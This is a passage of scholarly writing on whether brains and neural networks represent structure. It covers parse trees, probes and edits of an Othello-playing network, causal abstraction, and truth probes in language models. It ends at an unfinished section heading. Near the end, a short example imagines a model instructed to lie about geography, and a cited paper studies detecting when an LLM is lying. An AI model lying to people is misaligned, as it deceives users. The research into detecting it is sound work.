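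The strongest claim is that the speaker's head contains the rule in something like written form, so that parts of the rule correspond to parts of a physical state. Pylyshyn expressed this idea with a mapping F from symbols to physical states. In slightly different notation, for any expressions P and Q,

F(P & Q) = R(F(P), F(Q))

where R is some physical relation between the states for P and Q. If speakers stored the rule about noun phrases in this way, some part of the stored state would stand for "noun phrase", and the same kind of part would turn up in every other stored rule that mentions noun phrases. Pylyshyn saw nothing impossible in this. His colleague Edward Stabler had written a program that stored Chomsky's principles and consulted them as it parsed. But he knew of no argument that people do the same.

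Pylyshyn thought the evidence about trees was much better, because linguists seem to need the tree to state certain universal features of language. He had in mind limits on moving words around, like the one that rules out the question about Caoimhe. Pronouns provide a simpler example. In "He thinks that Fred is clever", "he" can't refer to Fred, but in "His mother thinks that Fred is clever", "his" can. Word order doesn't explain the difference, since both pronouns come before "Fred".

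The standard explanation, which the philosopher John Collins describes in *Invariance as the Mark of the Psychological Reality of Language*, is that a pronoun can't refer to the same person as a name that it c-commands. A word c-commands whatever it is directly grouped with, and everything inside that. "He" is directly grouped with "thinks that Fred is clever", so it c-commands "Fred" and can't refer to Fred. "His" is directly grouped only with "mother", so it doesn't c-command "Fred" and the rule doesn't stop it from referring to Fred.

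Pylyshyn inferred that the tree must be available to the system while it parses, but Devitt's distinction shows a gap in this inference. The rule about pronouns describes sentences, and a hearer only has to respect it. Something in her must respond differently to the two sentences, but we can't tell whether she builds a tree without evidence about what happens as she listens.

### An early response in the brain

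Pereplyotchik collects evidence of this kind, some of it from scalp electrodes that record changes in voltage while people read or listen. In 1991, Helen Neville and colleagues compared the sentence "The man admired Don's sketch of the landscape" with the ungrammatical "The man admired Don's of sketch the landscape". About 125 ms after "of" appeared in the ungrammatical sentence, they recorded a negative response at the left front of the head. "Don's headache of the landscape", which is odd in meaning, produced a different response about 400 ms after "headache".

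Angela Friederici and her colleagues found the same pattern when people listened to German. When they later tested a sentence that was wrong in both structure and meaning, roughly "The thunderstorm was in-the ironed", only the early response appeared. Pereplyotchik takes this to mean that the brain works out a sentence's structure before its meaning.

The early response has since become controversial. Karsten Steinhauer and John Drury argued in a 2012 review that many of these experiments had a design flaw. In Neville's sentences, "of" comes after "Don's" in one case and after "sketch" in the other. The brain may still be responding to the previous word 125 ms after "of" appears, so the difference could come from that word. A response around 600 ms is better established, but it also occurs with some sentences that are odd only in meaning.

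Even a reliable early response would be weak evidence for parse trees, because "Don's of" is a very unusual pair of words, and a system that tracked only which words tend to follow which could detect that.

A brain-imaging study from the same period provides better evidence. Christophe Pallier, Anne-Dominique Devauchelle and Stanislas Dehaene (2011) showed people twelve-word strings made up of phrases of different lengths. Activity in several language areas increased with phrase length, and in some of them it did so even when the experimenters had replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. Those strings had hardly any meaning, so the readers can't have been responding only to meaning.

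### Priming and garden paths

People tend to reuse sentence structures that they have just heard or spoken, which psychologists call structural priming. In an experiment by Kathryn Bock and Helga Loebell (1990), people said a sentence aloud and then described a picture of someone giving something to somebody. They could say either "giving the boy a toy" or "giving a toy to the boy". They were more likely to choose the version with "to" if they had just said something like "IBM moved a bigger computer to the Sears store". Pereplyotchik argues that they were reusing a structure, since the sentence they said first and their description of the picture share few words and mean different things.

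He calls the evidence from priming "decisive", which now seems too strong. Moving a computer to a shop and giving a toy to a boy both involve something ending up somewhere, so the meanings may be similar enough to explain the effect. Bock and Loebell had also found that a sentence like "The 747 was landing by the control tower" led people to use more passives, such as "was struck by lightning". But Jayden Ziegler and colleagues (2019) found that the effect disappeared when "by" was replaced with "near". If people had been reusing only the tree, the change of preposition shouldn't have mattered.

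Garden-path sentences, as psychologists call them, are more helpful because they lead readers astray by suggesting the wrong parse tree. One example is "The dealer sold the forgeries complained," which is grammatical and means that the dealer to whom someone sold the forgeries complained. Most readers take "sold" as the main verb and have to start again when they reach "complained".

Milder cases show up in people's eye movements. Keith Rayner, Marcia Carlson and Lyn Frazier (1983) gave people sentences about a spy who saw a cop "with binoculars" or "with a revolver", and found that readers' eyes stayed longer on the part just after "revolver". They explained this by a preference for the tree with fewer phrases:

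saw (the cop) (with a revolver)

saw ((the cop) (with a revolver))

Readers try the first grouping because the second has one more pair of brackets. The first grouping makes sense with binoculars, but people can't use a revolver to see, so readers who have chosen that grouping must revise it.

Devitt can explain this differently. He suspects that hearers go more or less directly from sounds to thoughts, without representing the sentence's structure. A reader of the sentence about forgeries would then start by thinking that the dealer sold them. Her mistake would be about the dealer, and we could explain it without assuming that she represents a parse tree.

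This seems possible for the dealer but harder to believe for the revolver. If readers were simply looking for a sensible thought, we wouldn't expect them to consider seeing with a revolver first. They might do so because "with" so often attaches to the verb. In *Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing*, a summary of his later book *Psychosyntax*, Pereplyotchik answers that the relevant frequencies are frequencies of structures. To learn that "with" usually attaches to the verb, a reader must have been keeping track of what it attaches to.

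Some experiments use sentences in which a word seems to be missing. In "The policeman saw the boy that the crowd at the party accused of the crime", the verb "accused" has no object after it. We understand that the crowd accused the boy, although "crowd" and "party" are closer to the verb. Janet Nicol and David Swinney (1989) played such sentences and flashed a word on a screen just as people heard "accused". People read "girl", which is related to "boy", faster than words related to the other nouns.

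Many linguists think the tree contains a silent element after "accused" that is linked to "the boy". Others write grammars without silent elements, and Pereplyotchik grants that the effect might come from the verb's meaning. On any of these views, the hearer uses how the words are grouped to connect the verb with a noun she heard a second or two earlier. This partly meets Orlandi's demand that a representation be able to stand in for something absent.

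### Can a wired-in rule be a represented rule?

Pereplyotchik argued in 2011 that if hearers build parse trees, then something must guide them in doing so, and they therefore represent a grammar, even if the rules are only embodied. His argument relies on a definition by the philosopher Martin Davies, under which a device implicitly represents a rule if a single state or mechanism in it is a common cause of all the steps the rule describes.

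Suppose three machines turn English nouns into plurals. The first has a separate circuit for each noun. The second has one circuit that adds an "s" to whatever goes in, and the third reads the instruction "add s" from its memory. All three get "cats" and "dogs" right, so all three conform to the rule. Only the second and third have a common cause for all their plurals, and we can test for this without opening the machines. Given an invented noun like "wug", the second and third will produce "wugs", but the first will produce nothing. Jean Berko tried this with young children in 1958, and most of them said "wugs".

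Pereplyotchik points out that for any computer that reads a grammar from its memory, engineers could build a circuit that performs the same computations without storing any rules. The computer uses the rules as data, so he concludes that the circuit does too, though this is disputed.

That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. A pilot can take a boat down a winding river by reading a chart. The banks would keep a drifting log on much the same course, but the log doesn't use them as a chart. The second machine is like the log because it has no part that looks up the rule.

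The machines also differ in how they can fail. If the third machine stops adding "s" because of a fault, the instruction is still in its memory, and we can say that the machine is disobeying it. If the second machine's circuit stops adding "s", nothing left in the machine means "add s". An embodied rule has no content that remains when the machine malfunctions, so it fails the test of possible error.

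A story that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 also illustrates why some rules must be embodied without being represented. A tortoise accepts "P" and "if P then Q" but won't accept Q until Achilles writes down the rule that allows the inference. The tortoise then asks for another rule for applying that one, and so on for ever. A parser that had to read each of its rules would have the same problem, so some of its rules must work without being read. The rules of grammar may be among them.

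Pereplyotchik's later summary is closer to Pylyshyn's position. He ranks embodiment below representation but above mere conformity, and says we have no decisive reason to think the brain stores grammatical rules as data. He still thinks embodied rules are psychologically real, and compares them to standing beliefs. Someone's belief that red strawberries are ripe might be only a disposition to infer "this is ripe" from "this is a red strawberry". But she can use that belief to plan a dessert, or give it up if she bites into a sour one. An embodied rule of grammar serves only one task, and the speaker can't change it by learning something about the world.

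### Are there any noun phrases?

A parse tree can be correct only if something could have the structure it describes, and it isn't obvious what that would be. Speech is a stream of sound, often without gaps between words, and nothing in the sound wave marks where a noun phrase ends or corresponds to a silent element in the tree.

Devitt holds that sentences are physical sounds and marks that really have grammatical properties. These properties are relational, like the bee's property of dancing *towards the clover*, which we couldn't find by examining the bee's movements alone. He expects that a sentence has its structure largely because of facts about people's minds and surroundings, but the structure is still a property of the sentence. On this view, the reader who takes "sold" as the main verb misrepresents something on the page.

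Rey agrees that hearers represent nouns and phrases, but he thinks these hardly ever exist in the world. According to Dupre's review, Rey concludes that our perception of language is systematically inaccurate, a view he calls "folieism". He compares linguists to scientists who study colour vision, who can explain what the visual system computes whether or not objects are really coloured.

On Rey's view, it is hard to explain why misparsing a garden-path sentence is a special kind of mistake. If no string of words has a parse tree, a reader who parses the sentence correctly also represents something that isn't there. Rey could answer that a man who sees a ripe tomato as green has made a mistake even if nothing is really coloured. But this answer requires a standard other than accuracy by which one illusion is better than another.

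Dupre asks how states could come to represent things that don't exist. Like Fodor, Rey looks for a symbol's basic use, the one its other uses depend on. We can call a short, aggressive man "a Napoleon" because people use the name for the emperor, and not the other way round. For things we never meet, the basic use might depend on what *would* trigger the symbol. Perhaps nobody has ever seen a perfect cube, but a perfect cube would make us think "cube". Dupre finds it much harder to imagine what the world would have to be like for someone to accurately perceive that a string of words breaks a particular rule of grammar.

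Alternatively, a symbol could get its content entirely from its role inside the system, as "and" gets its meaning from the inferences it allows. Dupre objects that the computations would then provide the whole explanation, and calling the symbols representations would add nothing. But he admits that some models of perception, in which the hearer tests hypotheses about what she is hearing, seem to need representations.

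Collins raises a different problem for Rey in an endnote to his reply to Devitt. We may have the illusion that there are words in the air, but nobody has the illusion of hearing a silent element or a c-command relation. These may shape what we seem to hear without being part of it.

### Structures that are not about anything

Collins thinks that Devitt and Rey are looking for something that linguistics doesn't need. Linguists' explanations refer to speakers' mental states, and would work equally well if no sentence outside the head had any grammatical structure. The linguist David Adger agrees, and argues in *What are Linguistic Representations?* (2021) that linguists mostly use "representation" to mean "structure", and that these structures aren't about anything.

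Adger traces this usage to Chomsky's early work. In the 1940s and 1950s, American linguists built their descriptions from recorded speech, so their symbols stood for features of what people had said. Chomsky kept the phrase "level of representation" but used it for structures that a set of rules generates independently of any recording. For Adger, a tree on paper represents a structure in someone's brain, much as a chemist's "H" stands for hydrogen. The structure in the brain, like the hydrogen itself, doesn't represent anything.

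Rey objects that the brain has to connect these structures with sounds, and can do so only by representing the sounds *as* nouns or phonemes. Adger replies that the brain needs only a transducer, a mechanism that turns a physical signal into an internal state by ordinary physical causes. In one experiment, the brains of premature babies responded much more to the difference between "b" and "g" than to the difference between male and female voices, although the voices differed more acoustically. Adger takes this as evidence that humans are born with such a mechanism.

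Adger's account explains WhyNots without mentioning aboutness. English speakers reject "Which woman did you wonder when left?" because their grammar can't build a well-formed structure from those words in that order. Adger can treat garden paths similarly. In "The old man the boats", the hearer picks the noun "man" instead of the verb, and then can't fit in the remaining words. We can say that this structure fails, as a key fails in the wrong lock, without calling it false.

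This works less well when nothing gets stuck. Suppose a friend says "The spy saw the cop with the binoculars" and means that the cop had them, but you group the words as if the spy had them. The structure you built is grammatical and every word fits, but you have still misunderstood your friend. To explain what went wrong, we have to compare your structure with something outside your head, most obviously the structure your friend had in mind.

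We explain your mistaken belief about what your friend meant by mentioning the tree you built, even if, as Adger could say, that belief is the only mistake. Parsing also involves a kind of check. When later words don't fit the tree, the reader goes back and changes it, much as an ant that hasn't reached its nest starts to search. The tree therefore functions in parsing as something that has to match the sentence.

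These facts suggest that a hearer's tree is correct if it groups the words as the speaker grouped them. Adger accepts that speakers have such structures in their brains, so a tree can be accurate even if Rey is right that there are no noun phrases in the sounds speakers make. If the words about the spy had come from throwing dice, there would be no right answer about who had the binoculars, although English grammar would still allow only certain groupings.

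## Board positions inside a network trained on Othello

Researchers can record and change any internal state of an artificial neural network, whereas nobody can yet change one branch of a hearer's parse tree and see how she then understands the sentence. One of the best-studied artificial networks is a small one that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens on C5, for example, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and Black's disc on E5, so it turns black.

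Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict each next move in the move lists of 20 million games. The network is similar to the models behind ChatGPT but smaller. The moves were legal but random, so there was no strategy to learn. The researchers gave the network no rules and no board, and represented each playable square with one of 60 arbitrary symbols. D5 never appears in the move lists because a disc is there from the start, but whether a later move is legal may depend on that disc's colour.

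Before training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time. After training, it was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that the network hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a second one without games that opened on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The second network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

The network might predict legal moves by keeping track of the board or by relying on many statistical shortcuts, and we can't tell which from its success alone.

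### Reading the board with a probe

As the network processes a game, each of its eight layers produces a list of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty using the numbers from one layer. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the 512 numbers, while a nonlinear probe has an extra layer of processing that lets it combine them in more complicated ways.

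The lowest error rates in any layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Because only the nonlinear probe did well, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was more accurate when they trained it to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. It classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe trained on the colours.

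We can see why with a little arithmetic. Suppose some weighted sum of the 512 numbers is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turn, +1 means that the disc is black, but on White's turn it means that the disc is white. If we also write Black's turn as +1 and White's as −1, and let +1 stand for a black disc, then

colour = owner × turn

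A linear probe can add its inputs but can't multiply them, so it can't work out a disc's colour even if the network's state contains both the disc's owner and whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe can, which is probably how Li and colleagues' probe succeeded. The network doesn't need the colours, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once we describe the discs as "mine" and "yours".

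### Could the probe be doing the work?

If so, the nonlinear probe was doing part of the computation, by turning owners into colours. A more powerful probe could do far more. Suppose a network's state contained only the list of moves so far. A probe that followed the rules of Othello could reconstruct the whole board from that list without error. Its success wouldn't show that the network had computed the board, because the probe would have done so itself.

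The untrained network's states also preserve some information about the moves. If the nonlinear probe had been reconstructing the board from the moves, it should have done reasonably well on that network too, but it got a quarter of the squares wrong. Nanda and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that training just made the list of moves easier to read, because their probe computes only a weighted sum, which can't work out the board from a list of moves.

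The paper's own baseline, a linear probe on an untrained network, is less helpful. It got only about 35% of squares right, whereas guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game got 61.8% right, so it is hard to know what the baseline measures.

### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed another way to find out how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Suppose a probe uses a language model's internal states to classify words as nouns, verbs and so on. It might do well just by memorising each word's usual category, such as that "walk" is usually a verb, without finding anything about grammar in those states.

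To test this, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Walk" might become a preposition and "table" an adverb, and each keeps its new label wherever it appears. They then train the same kind of probe on the random labels. The language model can't have learned these labels, so if the probe succeeds, it must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

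selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

In one experiment, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found about 94.3% accuracy on the real labels and 74.5% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 19.8 percentage points. The high accuracy on the real labels would have been misleading by itself.

Low selectivity can also mislead. Other tests in the same study suggested that this probe was more selective than its rivals, so the paper questions the assumption that random labels are learned by the probe alone. That assumption does seem doubtful, because each label depends only on the word's identity, which the language model's states usually contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that a control task can be too simple for a fair comparison. In real sentences "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always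 has the same label, so pure memorising works best.

Researchers still use control tasks, which they adapt to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state was. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

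Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that a network uses the information, which is why the Othello researchers also intervened.

### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues gave the trained network part of a game and chose one square. They then adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe gave a different answer for that square, and let the network finish its prediction. They had to repeat the adjustment in several layers because the later layers partly restored the original board.

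If the network uses its state to decide which moves are legal, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the *edited* board. When eight moves were legal on that board, for example, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions. Each illegal move among them counted as two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move it displaced.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much simpler edit:

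x′ = x + αp

Here x is the list of 512 numbers, p is the direction the linear probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the chosen square, and α is how far x is pushed along p. The table shows the average number of errors per case, scored against the edited board.

| Experiment | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
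| Li and colleagues, boards that can't occur in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc removed | 2.73 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.12 errors means about one wrong prediction in every 17 cases. The second row is especially informative because no sequence of legal moves leads to its boards, so the network can't have learned from examples which moves are legal on them.

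In these experiments, the vehicle is the network's activity along a certain direction, and the content is the state of a square. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often use the word "feature" for both. The claim that a network "has a feature for D5" might mean that D5 affects its predictions or that a particular direction stands for D5, and testing each claim would require different experiments.

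The edits change the network's predictions in the way the rules of Othello require, given the new state of the square. Li and colleagues also measured how much each square's state contributed to a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered most were nearly always the ones that made the move legal.

The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to work out the board before the legal moves, but from about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may predict them from the empty squares and a few simple facts about their neighbours. Editing the board representation still worked at this stage, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.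 Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses more than one method at once.

### Harding's three criteria

Information about the board and its effect on the predictions are two of the three things that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding would want to establish. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activity in a network represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

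1. Information. The pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use. The network uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation. It is possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

Harding wants to turn widely accepted ideas into experiments, and doesn't offer these criteria as a complete definition because philosophers disagree about the details. Researchers can test for information with probes. To test for use, they can remove the information from the network's state, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether performance suffers.

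Researchers can test for misrepresentation by correcting a suspected error and seeing whether the model does better. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is right, changing the state from "verb" to "noun" should make the model classify the sentence as grammatical. Researchers can also introduce an error, by changing a correct state to an incorrect one, and see whether the model does worse.

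The Othello network does well on the first two criteria. Information about the board is easy to read from the network, with far better results than for an untrained one. The edits are good evidence that the network uses this information. They replace the information about a square instead of removing it, which is more revealing in one respect, because removing information can make a network worse in many ways unrelated to the content.

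The edits also show that the state can misrepresent. Suppose the moves so far have left a black disc on D5 and a researcher edits the state to make it white. The network then predicts moves that would be legal if D5 were white but are illegal in the actual game. The edited state affects the predictions as it does when D5 really is white, so it seems to have the same content, which is now false. This can count as misrepresentation even though a researcher caused it, just as we said that ants on stilts had the wrong distance even though experimenters had glued the stilts on.

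Mistakes the network makes without interference would be better evidence. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, and its top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time. Researchers could check whether, in those cases, the probe finds a wrong disc that would make the illegal move legal. If correcting that disc removed the illegal prediction, we could explain the mistake in the same way as the one about "waltzes". The probe's errors alone aren't enough to show that the network has the board wrong, because the probe may have misread a correct state.

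*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls a separate criterion for misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. A separate test for misrepresentation may well be unnecessary, since an edit that demonstrates use often creates an error too, but we still need to know what would count as an error, for the same reason as with the frog.

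By a much weaker standard, representing is just carrying information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the Othello probe, which has an error rate of 1.7%, to illustrate how to discover what information a language model carries, and says that nothing special prevents such models from representing the world if this standard is right. But Dretske's reason for distinguishing representing from carrying information also applies here, so the edits are better evidence for representation than the probe's low error rate.

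### Later tests of the Othello claim

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. Using a method that didn't rely on labelled examples, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned similar features, which makes it less likely that the original finding was a quirk of one network. But as Landau and Keren argued about such comparisons, similarity between models doesn't show what their states represent, and matching features to a board doesn't show that the models use them.

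Keyon Vafa and colleagues were more sceptical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained Othello networks further on new tasks and found that they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This suggests that a network may rely on the board only as much as it needs to predict moves. The finding doesn't contradict the results of the edits, which concerned the original task. But we shouldn't assume that a network that represents the board for one purpose can use it for every other purpose, as a person looking at a real board could.

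### Two shapes and two faces

The network's representation of the board only partly explains how it predicts moves. We would also like to know which algorithm it applies to the board. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, we must be able to match states of the network with steps of the algorithm so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching step.

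The example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The answer is therefore "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square with a smile and a frown. It is "no" for two diamonds with a smile and a frown, because only the shapes match.

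An obvious algorithm has three steps:

- B₁: are the shapes the same?
- B₂: are the faces the same?
- Answer: do B₁ and B₂ agree?

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that they built by hand to do this. If we write a diamond as 1 and a square as 0, two of its units compute the following from the shapes x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both units are at 0 when the shapes are the same, and one unit is at 1 when they differ, so the two units together match B₁.

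Now suppose the network sees a diamond, a square and two smiling faces. The units are at (1, 0), and the answer is no. If we set them to (0, 0), the values they would have had for two diamonds, the answer should change to yes, because that is what the algorithm gives when we change B₁ to "the same". The network implements the algorithm if every matched pair of changes agrees in this way. In symbols,

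τ(result in the network after change i) = result in the algorithm after change ω(i)

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω matches changes to the one with changes to the other. Geiger and colleagues call this relation causal abstraction, because the algorithm leaves out many details of the network but keeps its causes and effects.

Networks that learn from examples rarely have a separate group of units for each variable. When researchers trained a network on this task, they couldn't find a group of units that matched B₁. They found a match only after rotating the axes used to describe the network's activity, much as we could describe a place by its distance to the northeast and northwest instead of north and east. Nanda and colleagues' directions for "mine" and "yours" are also combinations of many units.

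### When the network gets the shapes wrong

Suppose a network follows this algorithm almost perfectly, but a circle and an oval put it into the state that two identical shapes normally produce. It then gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues think it is natural to say that the network misrepresents the circle and the oval as the same, and that this helps explain its mistake.

But we could also describe a slightly different algorithm, in which B₁ is true when the shapes are "the same, or a circle and an oval". The faulty network implements that algorithm exactly, so on this description its state is correct. The frog example raises the same problem, because the frog's state could be read as meaning "fly or pellet".

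Geiger and colleagues suggest that the original algorithm may still give a better explanation. It is simpler, so it may predict more of what the network does, and the network may belong to a larger system that treats the answer as an error and corrects it. They accept that misrepresentation then depends on sometimes preferring a description that fits less exactly, which seems acceptable. For a trained network, we also know what the training rewarded. That training would have penalised the wrong answer about the circle and the oval, which gives us a reason, independent of our interests, to call the answer a mistake.

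### Any algorithm in almost any network

A more general problem is that if we may match states with steps however we like, we can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a theorem to this effect. It assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be numbered, as all possible sentences can;
- different inputs leave different states in every layer;
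- every layer has some state that would produce each possible answer;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit;
- the network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input that produced each network state and assign that state whatever value the algorithm would compute for that input. To imitate a change in the algorithm, the mapping can select a state that happens to produce the required answer. The mapping then does the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to produce different states for different inputs.

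Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice, even for networks that couldn't do the task. On a version of the same-or-different task, their most flexible mappings gave the right result in over 80% of interventions on an untrained network. They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". They looked for an algorithm that starts by checking the order of the names, and found a perfect match in untrained language models, which can't do this task at all.

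They didn't succeed with every algorithm. For one that copies the first item before doing anything else, the results stayed around 50%. They blame the limited capacity of their mappings, since the network's states did seem to contain the item. So the theorem shows that a mapping exists, but finding it may be difficult.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued decades earlier that, on simple definitions of computation, almost any physical object could count as running almost any program. Many philosophers thought they could avoid this conclusion by requiring the object's parts to have the right causes and effects. The new theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough, because the flexible mappings also give the correct effects of interventions.

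### Which mappings count?

Researchers usually respond by restricting the mappings. If they allow only linear ones, such as rotations, the theorem no longer applies. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues examined, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training. They improved roughly in step with the model's own performance, as we'd expect of a method that finds what the model has learned.

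But a rule that allows only linear mappings would be too simple. Some small networks seem to store sequences in a form that no linear mapping can pick out. Linear mappings aren't completely reliable either, since they sometimes gave the right answer more often than the network did, which suggests they had learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend deciding case by case which mappings to allow.

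A better test is whether a mapping still works on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it mostly failed. If the mapping had matched a step where the network checks the order of the names, it should have worked for any names.

Geiger and colleagues defend a similar requirement. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that can be mapped onto it, but deny that all these algorithms explain what it does. If a child really compares the two pairs, for instance, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down. We would have no reason to expect this if the algorithm existed only in the mapping.

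Williams and colleagues warn against assuming there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these is the only correct level. Likewise, one mapping might be better for controlling a network's answers and another for predicting its responses to new inputs. The lookup table is still a bad mapping, because it isn't a good guide to new inputs for any purpose.

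The Othello evidence stands up fairly well to this objection. Sutter and colleagues trained their mappings to make the interventions produce the intended results, whereas Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board, then used interventions as a separate test. They chose which layers to edit and how strongly, but these choices give far less freedom than a flexible mapping. Li and colleagues' edits also worked for boards that could never arise in play. And since Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single direction, the mapping itself can explain little of the success.

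### The Razor and the cost of a mapping

Pylyshyn compared representations to free parameters. The comparison is almost literal for flexible mappings, because a mapping is a set of adjustable numbers. A mapping with enough of these numbers will fit any network, so its success is uninformative.

The Razor, however, limits the number of representations, and the problem here is the mapping. With a flexible mapping, we might find only two representations in a network, B₁ and B₂, and still explain nothing. To justify positing a representation, we have to count the complexity of the mapping against it and ask what the representation lets us predict that we couldn't predict otherwise.

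The network's states for the squares of the board meet this standard. If we know the directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty", we can predict what the network will do after thousands of different edits. Without mentioning squares, we would need a separate description for each edit and would have no reason to expect the results to follow the rules of Othello. The case that the network represents the whole board is weaker late in the game, when the empty squares and a few of their neighbours may be enough for many predictions.

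These experiments give no similar reason to say that the network represents the rules of Othello. Some part of it must respond when a line of the opponent's discs ends in one of the player's own, but nobody has found a state that means "a move must trap a disc", or shown what would happen if that state were changed. Like the assumptions in Marr's theory of vision, the rules may be built into how the network works without being represented in it.

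## Truth and belief in language models

A state in the Othello network is correct if a certain square has the right kind of disc on it. The sentences that large language models produce about Paris, medicine and the law are also true or false, but we can't infer from this that anything inside the models has truth conditions. The sentence inside a fortune cookie is true or false because of what its words mean in English, even though the cookie itself doesn't represent anything.

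An inner state with its own truth conditions could be true while the printed sentence was false. Suppose we tell a model to lie about geography and it prints "Paris is in Spain". To lie reliably, it might use an inner state that correctly places Paris in France. If we changed that state to place Paris in Spain, the model should stop printing "Spain", because it would need a different answer to lie. This would be the same kind of evidence as the edited Othello boards.

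Most researchers have looked for a general "truth direction" rather than a separate state for every fact. A truth direction is a direction in a model's activity that separates true statements from false ones on any topic.

### Early truth probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. They recall in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when they added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing would get about 50%). The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

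A probe could fail like this if it detected whether two things are closely associated:

| Statement | True? | City and country associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |

Without the last two rows, we couldn't tell a probe for association from a probe for truth.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built sets of simple statements with and without "not". They first looked for the internal states that affected a model's answer. They gave the model the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced the model's internal states, one at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Some of the replacements that pushed the model towards "TRUE" were at the end of the statement, after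 the model had processed the whole sentence but before it answered.

To find a truth direction in these states, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

They report that changing a model's activity along such directions made it treat false statements as true, and true ones as false.

They also checked that the direction they had found didn't just track how likely the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model they tested gave France a higher probability than any other country. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones, so a probe for likely text would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

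### Do truth probes generalise?

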